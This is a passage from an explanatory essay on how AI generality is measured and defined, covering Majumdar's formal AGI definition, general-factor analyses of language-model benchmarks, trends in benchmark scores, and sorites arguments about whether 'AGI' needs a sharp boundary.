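| Classifying irises, difficulty by similar flowers | 419 programs | 0.75 | −0.32 |
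| Classifying irises, difficulty by number of questions | 419 programs | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Playing Atari games | 23 AI systems and a human reference | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Physical and social reasoning | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |

Individuals varied a lot within these groups. About 13 per cent of the people who did the mazes failed more often on easy ones than on hard ones. On the letter series, two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of that type but missed simple series of other types.

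The study also tested the psychologist Charles Spearman's idea that general intelligence is more evident in less able groups. If this held for the new measures, generality would fall as capability rose, but only one row of the table shows a clear fall. The very strong rise on the picture test is not good evidence for the opposite conclusion, because the test covered a narrow range of difficulty and, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn, its design may have caused the correlation.

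The one clear fall also depends on how the study graded difficulty. The 419 programs had to identify the species of 150 iris flowers from the size of their petals and sepals. In one analysis, a flower counted as difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. In the other, it counted as difficult if a decision tree, which asks a series of questions about the measurements, needed many questions to identify it. Switching from the first measure to the second changed the correlation from negative to slightly positive. A linear classifier replaced a neural network as the most capable program, and a different program became the most general, even though every program's answers stayed the same.

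A low score for generality can also mean that the difficulty scale is wrong. In one test, rats had to recognise a scent they hadn't met before, after learning up to 72 others. Their success hardly depended on how many scents they had to remember, so their generality was low. Researchers usually assume that a rat does well until its memory is full and then fails, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues take this result as a reason to doubt that the test measures a fixed memory capacity. The low score may not mean that the rats specialise in some odd selection of scents.

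Different rows of the table are not directly comparable. For the Atari games and the two tests of apes, the study rated a problem's difficulty by how well other players or subjects did on it. A problem that many of them did well on therefore counted as easy, which makes a typical individual look general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say their results suggest that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of 2021, but this conclusion depends on how sound the difficulty scales are.

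### Generality relative to a distribution

Majumdar concludes that any claim about AGI must specify a set of tasks, a distribution over them, a way of scoring performance and a resource budget. His formal definition has nine requirements. The system must do well on most tasks, adapt to a new task, benefit from earlier tasks, combine tasks it can do separately, and cope with small changes to tasks. It must also pursue goals that people state in general terms, gain from using tools, judge its chances of success accurately, and respect constraints.

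Some of these requirements oddly exclude a perfect system. Scores go no higher than 1, so a system that scored 1 on every task without tools couldn't gain anything from using them. It would fail the requirement on tools and so wouldn't count as an AGI under Majumdar's definition. A system that needs no practice would likewise fail the requirement to benefit from earlier tasks.

Majumdar's first theorem shows that changing the distribution of weight across tasks can change whether a system passes. His proof takes one task that a system does well and one that it does badly. The system passes if all the weight is on the first task and fails if it is all on the second. Likewise, the ranking of the desk assistant and the household robot depended on how much physical tasks counted.

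Another of Majumdar's theorems shows that, for a finite set of tasks, the lowest average a system can get under any distribution is its score on its worst task, because all the weight could be put there. Majumdar infers that no standard based on a fixed average score can be independent of the distribution. But the theorem also implies that a system that scored at least 0.8 on every task in the set would average at least 0.8 under any distribution. People who require an AGI to do *everything* that a typical person can do at a computer therefore need to choose a set of tasks, but they don't need to choose weights.

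### How fragile the verdict is

Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can make a system no longer count as an AGI. He measures changes by total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same group of tasks. If a hospital's share of emergency cases rises from 10 to 12 per cent and the proportions within each category stay the same, the distance is 0.02.

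His theorem is weaker than the claim. Suppose the definition requires a score of at least 0.7 on at least 95 per cent of tasks, so that a system may fall short on 5 per cent. The theorem guarantees only that a change larger than 0.05 can overturn the verdict. The change needed depends on how close the system is to the line. If it falls short on 1 per cent of tasks, the change must be larger than 0.04. If it falls short on exactly 5 per cent, any change that adds weight to those tasks is enough. The same is true of any cut-off, not just one for general intelligence.

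The average score is much more stable. If every score lies between 0 and 1, the average can't move by more than the total-variation distance. A distance of 0.02 means that 2 per cent of the weight has moved from some tasks to others. The average changes most when that weight moves between tasks scoring 0 and tasks scoring 1, so an average of 0.80 would stay between 0.78 and 0.82. Someone who holds the degree view can accept Majumdar's theorem, because a small change in the weights can overturn the yes-or-no verdict but hardly affects the average.

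Not every graded score is so stable. Majumdar also defines a score that is a system's lowest result after its worst results are left out, up to a set share of the tasks. Suppose that share is 5 per cent, and a system scores 0.9 on 96 per cent of its tasks and 0 on the other 4 per cent. Its average is 0.864, and Majumdar's score is 0.9. If 2 per cent of the weight moves to the tasks it fails, the average drops to 0.846. But the failed tasks now make up 6 per cent of the total, which is over the limit, so Majumdar's score drops to 0.

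A hospital that cares more about rare failures than about the average can avoid this jump by looking at the failure rate itself, which rose only from 4 to 6 per cent. Like the average, the failure rate can't change by more than the total-variation distance. But neither figure is much help if the new tasks are very different from the old ones. A hospital can learn little about how well a model would work on a ward from its results on school exams, because the total-variation distance between the two sets of tasks could be close to 1.

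Majumdar's theorem about robustness contains a mistake. He argues that a system can't be robust if some permitted change, such as rewording the instructions, makes it noticeably worse on any tasks with positive weight. But his definition allows some failures. If rewording harms performance on 1 per cent of tasks and the definition allows 5 per cent, the system still counts as robust. The theorem is correct only if the definition allows no failures.

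Majumdar also draws the wrong conclusion from a theorem about practice. Suppose a system practises on *n* tasks drawn from the distribution, and *I* measures how much information it retains about them. The expected gap between its average score on those tasks and its average across the whole distribution is at most √(2*I*/*n*). With *I* = 2 and 400 tasks, that limit is 0.1. Majumdar says that when *I* is small, good practice results can't reliably show that the system will do well on other tasks. The formula supports the opposite, because a smaller *I* lowers the limit on the expected gap. Practice results are most misleading when a system has memorised the answers, which makes *I* large.

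### Whether anyone can certify AGI

Finally, Majumdar claims that no procedure can always tell from a system's description whether it is an AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, which rules out such a procedure for any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. The theorem follows from Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

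Suppose we had a perfect certifier and one system that we knew was an AGI. To find out whether some program ever stops, we could build a new system that first runs the program and then behaves exactly like the known AGI. The new system is an AGI if the program stops, and otherwise it never gets past running the program. We could therefore use the certifier to determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

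This argument assumes that systems can run indefinitely, but Majumdar's definition gives them a resource budget. If the budget is an hour, the certifier can run the new system for an hour and see whether it has finished. If there are finitely many tasks, and each can unfold in finitely many ways, the certifier could in principle check every case. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but Rice's theorem would not apply.

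Even without a budget, the theorem would rule out only a procedure that is right about every possible system, so an evaluator could still estimate how well a particular system performs. If the evaluator draws 1,000 tasks at random from the chosen distribution, the average score on them has at least about a 98.7 per cent chance of being within 0.05 of the true average. Suppose the definition allows a failure rate of 5 per cent and the system fails 20 of the 1,000 tasks. If its true failure rate were over 5 per cent, the chance of seeing so few failures would be less than one in 100,000. Majumdar argues that an AI can't improve itself by a method that relies on certifying its successors as AGIs, but it could test them on samples in the same way.

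Majumdar also calls predictions of when AGI will arrive "category errors" unless they specify the tasks and how to evaluate them. A forecaster can meet this objection by stating which jobs count, the weight of each, the required score and the budget.

Systems with failure rates close to the 5 per cent limit remain hard to classify. A sample of 1,000 tasks can't show whether a system's true rate is slightly above or below the limit. Distinguishing a true rate of 4.9 per cent from the limit would take well over 100,000 tasks, and even then a slight change in the distribution of tasks could reverse the classification. The evaluator could still accurately report a failure rate of about 5 per cent in either case.

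## Whether abilities arrive together or one by one

A system's average score can rise because one ability has improved a lot or because all of them have improved a little. If general intelligence depends on a shared core, strengthening that core should raise scores on seemingly unrelated tasks, and completing it might raise them suddenly. If it is only a collection of separate skills, improving one should leave most of the others unchanged unless developers work on those too.

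Developers usually work on many skills at once, which makes the two views hard to tell apart. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes the problem using two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do that work because customers want all of the abilities. Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, would look much the same in either world.

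### Why people who do well on one test do well on others

In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. Psychologists have since found the same positive correlations in many populations, and they call the general factor behind them *g*. They summarise the correlations with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. If all the scores rose and fell together, this sum would capture all the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that it usually captures 40 to 60 per cent in human tests.

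If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component captures a share of the variance equal to (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. Ten tests with a correlation of 0.4 give 46 per cent. The share falls as tests are added. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 75 per cent for two tests, 60 per cent for five and 51 per cent for forty.

A large first component doesn't prove that people have a single central ability. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, independent skills, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Two tests then share about 25 skills, and their scores correlate at about 0.5, although no skill is more important than any other. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation of this kind in 1916. Other psychologists think that abilities help one another develop, as learning to read helps a child learn history.

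Moreover, *g* describes how people differ, so we can learn little from it about what they have in common. If a town's thousand inhabitants were identical copies of one woman, all with the same schooling, their test scores would differ only by luck, so there would be no correlations and no *g*. Each of them could still learn to captain a ship or prove a theorem. Whatever makes humans more general than chimpanzees is presumably shared by nearly all humans, so it can't explain why some score higher than others.

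*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, calls *g* a misnomer for a similar reason. *g* shows that people's abilities correlate, not that people are good at everything. A comment under the post adds that the correlation need not exist in AIs. Another commenter compares *g* to a "sports quotient", which would predict a good deal because someone who weighs 500 pounds will usually lose to someone who weighs 150 at tennis, basketball and sprinting. But a reply points out that Olympic athletes have a wide range of body types.

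### Spearman's law in machines

Spearman found a similar pattern in mental tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.78 in a low-ability group but 0.47 in a normal-ability group. Psychologists call this Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

The law may only reflect how psychologists test people. People in abler groups often differ less in ability, so luck accounts for more of the difference between their scores, which lowers the correlations. The tests may also be too easy for abler people to need much general ability. When Fogarty and Stankov gave the abler group harder problems in 1995, that group had higher correlations than the less able group, contrary to the law.

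Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, asked whether correlations between tasks also weaken among more capable machines. The first dataset came from a 2015 contest in which 23 programs played 49 video games that were new to them. Each game had five levels, for 245 tasks in total, and each program tried each task five times. The average correlation between tasks was 0.106, so a program that won one game was only slightly more likely than the others to win another.

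Hernández-Orallo then sorted the programs by ability and compared groups of weaker and stronger ones. The correlation was about the same in all of them. He also tried giving stronger groups harder tasks. The contest's own levels had almost no relation to how often programs won, so he counted a task as hard if most programs failed it. With this measure, correlations rose slightly with ability in some comparisons, which is the opposite of Spearman's law.

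The second experiment used simple worlds, each run by one of 256 rules for updating a row of cells. One of these, Rule 110, can carry out any computation. Hernández-Orallo put a small program on a ring of 21 cells, where it could move and change the cell it was on while the rule changed the others. The program earned more reward when there were more 1s nearby. Across 400 random programs and all 256 rules, the average correlation was 0.125.

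Random programs surprisingly appeared to have some general ability because a program that kept writing 1s did fairly well under many rules. When Hernández-Orallo reversed the reward for half the tasks, so that programs needed to be near 0s instead, and let the programs detect their rewards, the correlation fell to 0.004. The earlier correlation came mostly from a feature the tasks shared, which a single trick could exploit.

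Neither experiment supports Spearman's law of diminishing returns for machines, but neither is strong evidence against it. The contest had few programs, and all the programs in both experiments were weak. The law might apply only to much more capable systems.

### One factor in language models' scores

Language models' scores on different tests vary together much more closely. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* analyses 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. One component captures 90 per cent of the variation in scores. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, who found a figure of about 66 per cent across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used 4,395 openly available models and 19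 kinds of question from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks.

| Analysis | Systems | Tests | Captured by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernández-Orallo, video games | 23 programs | 245 | 22% |
| Hernández-Orallo, reversed rewards | 256 random programs | 256 | 1% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 language models | 12 | 66% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 language models | 5 | 90% |
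| Kearns | 4,395 language models | 19 | 72% of shared variation |

These percentages are only roughly comparable, because a battery of five tests gives a higher share than a battery of forty with the same correlations, and Kearns's figure leaves out variation specific to a single test. Still, one factor also dominates in other analyses. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a share of almost 70 per cent, with up to three components larger than random data would produce. Epoch AI found that one component captured about half the variation in its much broader collection of benchmarks.

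*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports that the factor explains nearly all the differences between models on two broad benchmarks, but much less on tests of mathematics, multi-step reasoning and following instructions.

### Release dates, size and training data

Newer models tend to be better at everything, and this alone can produce a strong correlation between test scores. Suppose developers release models steadily over five years, and scores on two tests rise by ten points a year for unrelated reasons. Individual models differ from the trend by about five points on each test, and their deviations on the two tests are independent. Across all the models, the two scores correlate at about 0.89, but among models from any one half-year, the correlation is only about 0.08.

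Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own figures, where the median correlation between benchmarks is 0.73. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* corrects for it by removing a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark. The general factor's share drops from 90 to 77 per cent, but all ten pairs of benchmarks still correlate positively. Release dates therefore explain only part of the factor.

Models released on the same day can still differ greatly in their number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Kearns's sample ranged from under one billion parameters to over 140 billion. After Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. With 19 tests and an average correlation of 0.48, one component would still account for about half the variation in scores.

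Kearns nevertheless concludes that the dominant factor is "illusory", a stand-in for size. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the preferred analysis both included size and replaced straight lines with S-shaped curves for the relation between ability and score. It produced three factors, with 41, 36 and 14 per cent, instead of the single factor with 72 per cent. But an analysis that used the curves without size also produced three factors, with 41, 37 and 14 per cent. So the curves broke up the dominant factor, not the inclusion of size.

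Model size and a shared core ability may not be competing explanations. Extra parameters could strengthen a core ability, or they could add capacity for each separate skill. If they strengthen a core ability, controlling for size removes part of the effect the analysis is meant to detect.

Shared training data is a more direct rival explanation for scores rising together. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text from the internet. A larger and better collection contains more law, chemistry and programming, so a model's scores in all three could rise together even if it learned each subject separately. Developers also know which benchmarks people watch and try to improve their scores on them.

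Epoch AI found a hint of such choices in its second component, which was barely larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on this component if they were good at office tasks and operating computers but relatively poor at advanced mathematics and understanding video. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and other work that models do on their own, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

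A better test would check whether an unusual ability that no developer had trained for improves with general capability. Epoch AI suggests this test but points out that outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which abilities are unusual for a model.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* argues that models have begun to specialise. On four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among models from September 2024 onwards. The later figure comes from just four models, which can produce at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

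Some benchmarks had also become too easy for the best models, which left less variation to analyse, the same problem that affects Spearman's law. When the paper adds models one at a time in order of release and analyses the whole set after each addition, the factor's share stays above 90 per cent. Models may be specialising, but these results are weak evidence for it.

The paper's other evidence is a set of negative correlations that its own calculation produces. Once it removes the general factor from the scores on five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations become negative, and the average is −0.24. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting a model's average score from each of its scores. The differences must add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on at least one other. With five tests,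 this makes the average correlation about −0.25, whether or not models specialise.

Competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science (0.59), as did school arithmetic with programming (0.53). These pairs may reflect two real groups of skills, although 19 models are too few to be confident.

### Correlation and level

A high correlation between two tests means that the same models do best on both, but those models may be good at only one of them. If three models score 80, 85 and 90 on a law exam and 2, 3 and 4 on a set of mazes, the correlation is perfect, although all three are bad at mazes. A test on which every model scores zero has no variation, so it can't contribute to a general factor. Abilities can therefore correlate strongly and still reach a useful level years apart. On Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and none for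 storing long-term memories.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. They then gave ten recent models three tests adapted from those psychologists use with people. In one, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token. The token then moves to a box it hasn't been in before, and the player should avoid opening boxes that can't contain it.

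Eleven people, relying on memory, scored 0.96 out of 1 on the easy picture version and 0.88 on the hard one. They were nearly perfect when they had a record of their moves, so their main difficulty was remembering where they had looked. The models always had such a record, but several still scored close to zero on the hard picture version because they struggled to use the information they had. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it also received the same information as text.

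On the text versions, the best models matched or outperformed the people. Scores on the three tests also correlated positively with scores on standard benchmarks. A model's general ranking can therefore indicate fairly well how it compares with other models without reliably showing whether it can keep track of a dozen boxes in a picture.

### How fast scores have risen

If a shared core appeared suddenly, a measure that combines many tests should show it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale for comparing models, giving more credit for success on harder benchmarks. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

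| Date | Model | Index |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 |

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Since September 2024 it has risen by about 14 points a year. Even so, no single release stands out as a large improvement in every ability at once.

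Scores on a single benchmark can jump while the index rises steadily. For each test, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its index. Suppose that as the index rises from 146 to 154, the score rises from 12 to 88 per cent on a benchmark with a steep curve, but only from 40 to 60 per cent on one with a shallow curve. At 14 index points a year, both changes take about seven months. Someone who looked only at the first benchmark might think that models had suddenly acquired a new ability.

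METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 one of 320 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

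Time horizons are better evidence about capability than about generality, because METR's tasks are mostly about software. Whether their growth looks smooth depends on the scale of the graph. Doubling at a steady rate makes a straight line on a graph where each step up doubles the time, but on an ordinary graph it looks flat for years and then rises steeply. That bend is not a threshold, because the rate of doubling is the same before and after it.

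The steepest rise came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the test was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50 per cent, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, a revised paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent on 24 July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September.

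GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. The lower score comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which it uses to compare models fairly, and the higher one from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the information a model works with over a long session. The 37-point gap therefore shows how much the same model's abilities can depend on its tools, which are part of its resource budget, rather than progress over time. The foundation says it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

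### Sudden gains and pass-or-fail scoring

A rise from under 1 per cent to over 60 in six months could come from crossing a threshold or from gradual improvement, as with the job of 100 steps. Jason Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities were missing from smaller language models and appeared in larger ones, and called these abilities "emergent". Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the tests. Kearns cites their work as evidence that different ways of scoring can give conflicting answers about whether an ability is emergent.

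Suppose a robot has to build a bookcase in ten steps, and one mistake ruins it. Each new version of the robot is a little more reliable at every step, and mistakes are independent. A test could give partial credit for the share of steps the robot gets right, or it could pass the robot only if it finishes the bookcase.

| Steps right on average | Finished bookcases |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
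| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

If a tester gave each version 50 attempts, the first two versions would probably finish no bookcases. The tester might conclude that the robot couldn't build furniture, and later that it had suddenly learned, even though its step scores had been improving all along.

Pass-or-fail scores are still useful, since users need the whole task done. Some jumps may also be more than an effect of scoring. Grokking, the sudden improvement that Ruthenis cites, may involve a real change in how a neural network solves a problem. To tell the difference, researchers need to score the steps as well as the result, and preferably examine the network itself.

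### What a smooth average can hide

An average can also make abrupt changes look gradual. Suppose a system takes 40 tests and scores either 0 or 100 on each. If it masters one more test each month, its average rises by a steady 2.5 points a month, even though it gained each ability suddenly. If it masters 30 tests at once, its average jumps by 75 points.

The steady rise of Epoch's index is therefore good evidence against one kind of threshold. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, no released model seems to have gained a core that immediately made it far better at most of the benchmarks. But the index can't rule out sudden gains in single abilities at different times, a core that language models already had before 2023, or a core that no model has yet.

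A steady rise in the index is also weak evidence against a core that takes effect slowly. Ruthenis's general algorithm, for instance, would have little influence when it first formed. If developers then strengthened it over several releases, the index might rise steadily even though the algorithm had formed all at once. Even the faster change that Ruthenis expects, within a single training run, would be hard to see in scores from finished models released months apart.

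Developers could look for such a change by saving many copies of a model during one training run and giving each copy a set of tests that have as little in common as possible, with partial credit for incomplete answers. If a shared core formed suddenly and took effect at once, scores on most of the tests should start to rise faster at the same copy. If the model learned its skills separately, the scores should start to rise faster at different copies. Developers would have to repeat the experiment with the training material in a different order, because a new batch of varied and useful text could also improve many scores at once.

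## Whether a category needs a sharp boundary

Suppose developers ran that experiment many times and never saw a shared core form suddenly. Systems would then gradually become more general, and someone might argue that "AGI" is therefore meaningless.

The argument begins with a system that can compute 10,000 functions, spread over everything people do by thinking. Everybody agrees that it is general. Its owner then blocks one function, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the system still seems general. The owner carries on, blocking one function at a time:

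1. A system that can compute all 10,000 functions is general.
2. If a general system loses one function, it is still general.
3. Therefore a system that can compute only one of the functions is general.

After 9,999 removals, the system might only be able to tell odd numbers from even ones, so the conclusion that it is still general is absurd. The argument also works in reverse. A system with one function is narrow, and adding one function never makes a narrow system general, so even the system with all 10,000 is narrow. If no single step takes a system from narrow to general or back, there seems to be no line between the two.

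### Heaps, tall people and function sets

Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), philosophers usually credit it to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC. If one grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, then a million grains don't make a heap either. By the same reasoning, if a man of two metres is tall, and losing a millimetre never stops a tall man being tall, then a man of one metre is tall.

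A sorites argument needs a series of cases ordered along a dimension that decides whether a word applies. Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must clearly apply at one end and clearly not apply at the other. Height provides such a series for "tall", because a person can lose a centimetre of height in only one way, but a system can lose its functions in any order. If the 10,000 functions are divided equally among 100 fields, an owner who blocks 9,900 of them might leave one complete field, such as arithmetic, or one function in every field. The first system is clearly narrow, but people might be unsure about the second. "Heap" is a closer comparison than "tall", because a million grains spread thinly over a gymnasium floor don't make a heap.

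The differences between neighbouring systems may not be small either. Removing the ability to follow instructions might also remove thousands of other functions, and the second premise would then be clearly false for that step. The owner can avoid this by filtering the system's answers instead of changing its algorithm. But Ruthenis, who judges a mind by the algorithm inside it, could then say that the system is still general after the last removal. The argument therefore works best against people who judge generality by what a system can do.

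### Which step fails

Refusing to draw a line does not solve the problem. If the first system in the series is general and the last is not, some system must be the last general one, yet it seems implausible that one function could make the difference. Most philosophers reject the second premise, that one function can't make the difference, but they disagree about what is wrong with it.

Epistemicists hold that every vague word has a sharp boundary whose position we can't discover. On this theory, exactly one removal makes the system narrow, and the second premise is false for that removal. Suppose we are sure that the boundary lies among 4,000 consecutive removals and think each equally likely. The premise is so tempting because each step then has a 99.975 per cent chance of being sound, even though one of them must fail.

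If "AGI" has a sharp but hidden boundary, "This system is AGI" is either true or false for every system, including those that no test could ever settle. Timothy Williamson, a leading epistemicist, thinks the boundary depends on how speakers as a whole use the word, in ways too complicated for anyone to work out. If so, the boundary can move when usage changes, and a system could become AGI because people had started to talk differently. A hidden boundary would also be no evidence of a threshold in the machines themselves, just as an exact height at which men become tall would not mark any change in their bodies.

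Supervaluationists think the way we use a word leaves several boundaries admissible. They call a statement true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. If any cut-off from 5,000 to 9,000 functions is admissible, a system with 9,500 is AGI, a system with 2,000 is not, and the statement that a system with 7,000 is AGI is neither true nor false. On this view the second premise is false, because some removal crosses the cut-off wherever we put it. But no single removal crosses it on every admissible choice, and critics find it hard to accept that some removal makes the difference when no particular one does.

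This theory preserves comparisons between borderline systems. When one system can do everything another can and more, the statement "if the weaker system is AGI, so is the stronger one" is true wherever the cut-off falls. The theory also makes "either this system is AGI or it isn't" true, even when neither half of the statement is true on its own.

A third group of theories allows statements to be partly true. Suppose the truth of "this system is general" falls evenly from 1 for the full system to 0 for the system with one function. Removing each function then lowers the statement's truth by about 0.0001. On a standard rule, "if this system is general, so is the next" falls short of full truth by the same amount, so each step is about 0.9999 true. These small shortfalls add up over 9,999 steps. A system with 7,000 functions would be AGI to a degree of about 0.7.

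Degrees of truth are different from degrees of generality. Men of 2.0 and 2.1 metres are both simply tall, although one is taller. Likewise, two systems could both be AGI to degree 1 while one was far more general. Degrees of truth also have problems. Somebody has to justify giving a statement a value of 0.7 rather than 0.65. On the usual rules, when "this system is AGI" is half true, "it is AGI and it isn't" is also half true, though most of us would call that a contradiction. And using a single scale of truth means ranking every pair of statements, even when one is about the desk assistant and the other about the household robot.

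The boundary of a vague word may also shift with the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes an experiment in which the philosopher Diana Raffman and two psychologists confirmed her prediction that how people classify items in a gradual series depends on the direction they are going. Someone going from blue patches to green ones eventually switches to "green", and on the way back still says "green" for some patches they had called blue. If people judge AI the same way, the same system may seem narrow to someone who has watched programs improve since the days of spam filters, and general to someone who starts with a human and imagines removing abilities.

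None of these theories implies that there are no heaps or tall people. The philosopher Peter Unger did accept that conclusion in the 1970s, arguing that vague words such as "child" strictly speaking apply to nothing. Anyone who uses the sorites argument to show that nothing could ever be AGI would also have to accept that there are no children.

### The continuum fallacy

Yudkowsky calls a related argument about general intelligence a continuum fallacy. The argument starts from the fact that a tiny program can solve some problems that no general mind could, such as recovering a string from its hash. No intelligence is therefore perfectly general, according to the argument, and there is only a continuum of systems able to solve more and more problems. The conclusion is that there is nothing remarkable about how much more humans can learn than chimpanzees, and that AI will not make a sharp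 jump by acquiring some central set of abilities.

Neither inference is sound. Even if no mind at the top of the scale is perfectly general, there may still be gaps lower down. And a scale without gaps can have very different things at its ends. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived roughly six million years ago. At 25 years per generation, about 240,000 generations separate that ancestor from a woman alive today. No daughter in her maternal line was very different from her mother, yet humans can now send probes to Mars, which the ancestor could not do.

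The charge refutes the claims that "general intelligence" is an empty category and that it is useless because it has no exact edge. It also corrects the function-set argument, whose conclusion that "Is it AGI?" has no answer until somebody chooses a cut-off holds only for borderline systems. A pocket calculator isn't AGI on any reasonable cut-off, so we can answer the question for the calculator without choosing one.

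For those systems, the charge doesn't refute the degree theorist's main point, that a verdict is partly a decision. If a system can do 7,000 of the 10,000 functions and people know exactly which, they can't settle whether it is AGI by testing it further. The charge also doesn't prove that AI will make a jump, because a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. A case for a jump needs separate evidence, such as evidence of a shared core.

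Even if the verdict is a decision, some decisions are better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a speaker can't make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. Such a definition departs from ordinary meaning for a special purpose, and we can judge it by how simple it is, how fruitful it is, and how much of ordinary usage it preserves. A definition of AGI that included calculators would fit ordinary usage badly.

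We can't even say exactly which systems are borderline. Twilight lies between day and night, but it doesn't begin at any obvious moment. If people agreed to call systems with 5,000 to 9,000 functions "possibly AGI", someone could ask why a system with 4,999 didn't qualify.

### The cut-off inside "can compute"

The function-set measure is vague in the same way as the word it was supposed to replace. Strictly, a system computes a function only if it gives the right output for every input. By that standard people can hardly compute anything, since everyone sometimes makes mistakes even in addition. To say that people can add, we have to accept some rate of error. If 95 per cent correct is enough, 94.9 per cent seems enough too, which starts a new sorites argument. Every function in the set needs such a cut-off.

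Suppose an assistant attempts each of ten tasks many times, with the results below. The last three columns show whether each task belongs to the assistant's set when we require success 99, 90 or 60 per cent of the time.

| Task | Success rate | 99% required | 90% required | 60% required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up a bill | 99.9% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convert a temperature | 99.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
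| Read a label | 97% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Translate a menu | 95% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plan a route | 92% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise a letter | 91% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Identify a plant | 85% | No | No | Yes |
| Book a train | 75% | No | No | Yes |
| Fill in a tax form | 65% | No | No | Yes |
| Repair a program | 40% | No | No | No |
| **Tasks in the set** | | **2** | **6** | **9** |

The same assistant can do two, six or nine of the tasks, depending on how reliable a system must be before we say it can do a task. That choice can also reverse the inclusion order of two systems. Suppose a rival succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time on the first four tasks and 50 per cent of the time on the other six. If we require 99 per cent reliability, the rival can do everything the assistant can, plus two more tasks, but if we require only 90 per cent, the assistant can do everything the rival can, plus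 two more.

Graded scores avoid these cut-offs by using the success rates themselves. If the ten tasks count equally, the assistant averages 84 per cent and the rival 70. If a software update made the assistant three percentage points worse at every task, its average would fall by three points. The set of tasks that meet the cut-off would lose both its members at 99 per cent, shrink from six to four at 90 per cent and stay the same at 60 per cent. Someone who tracked only the set might therefore report a collapse or no change, depending on the cut-off.

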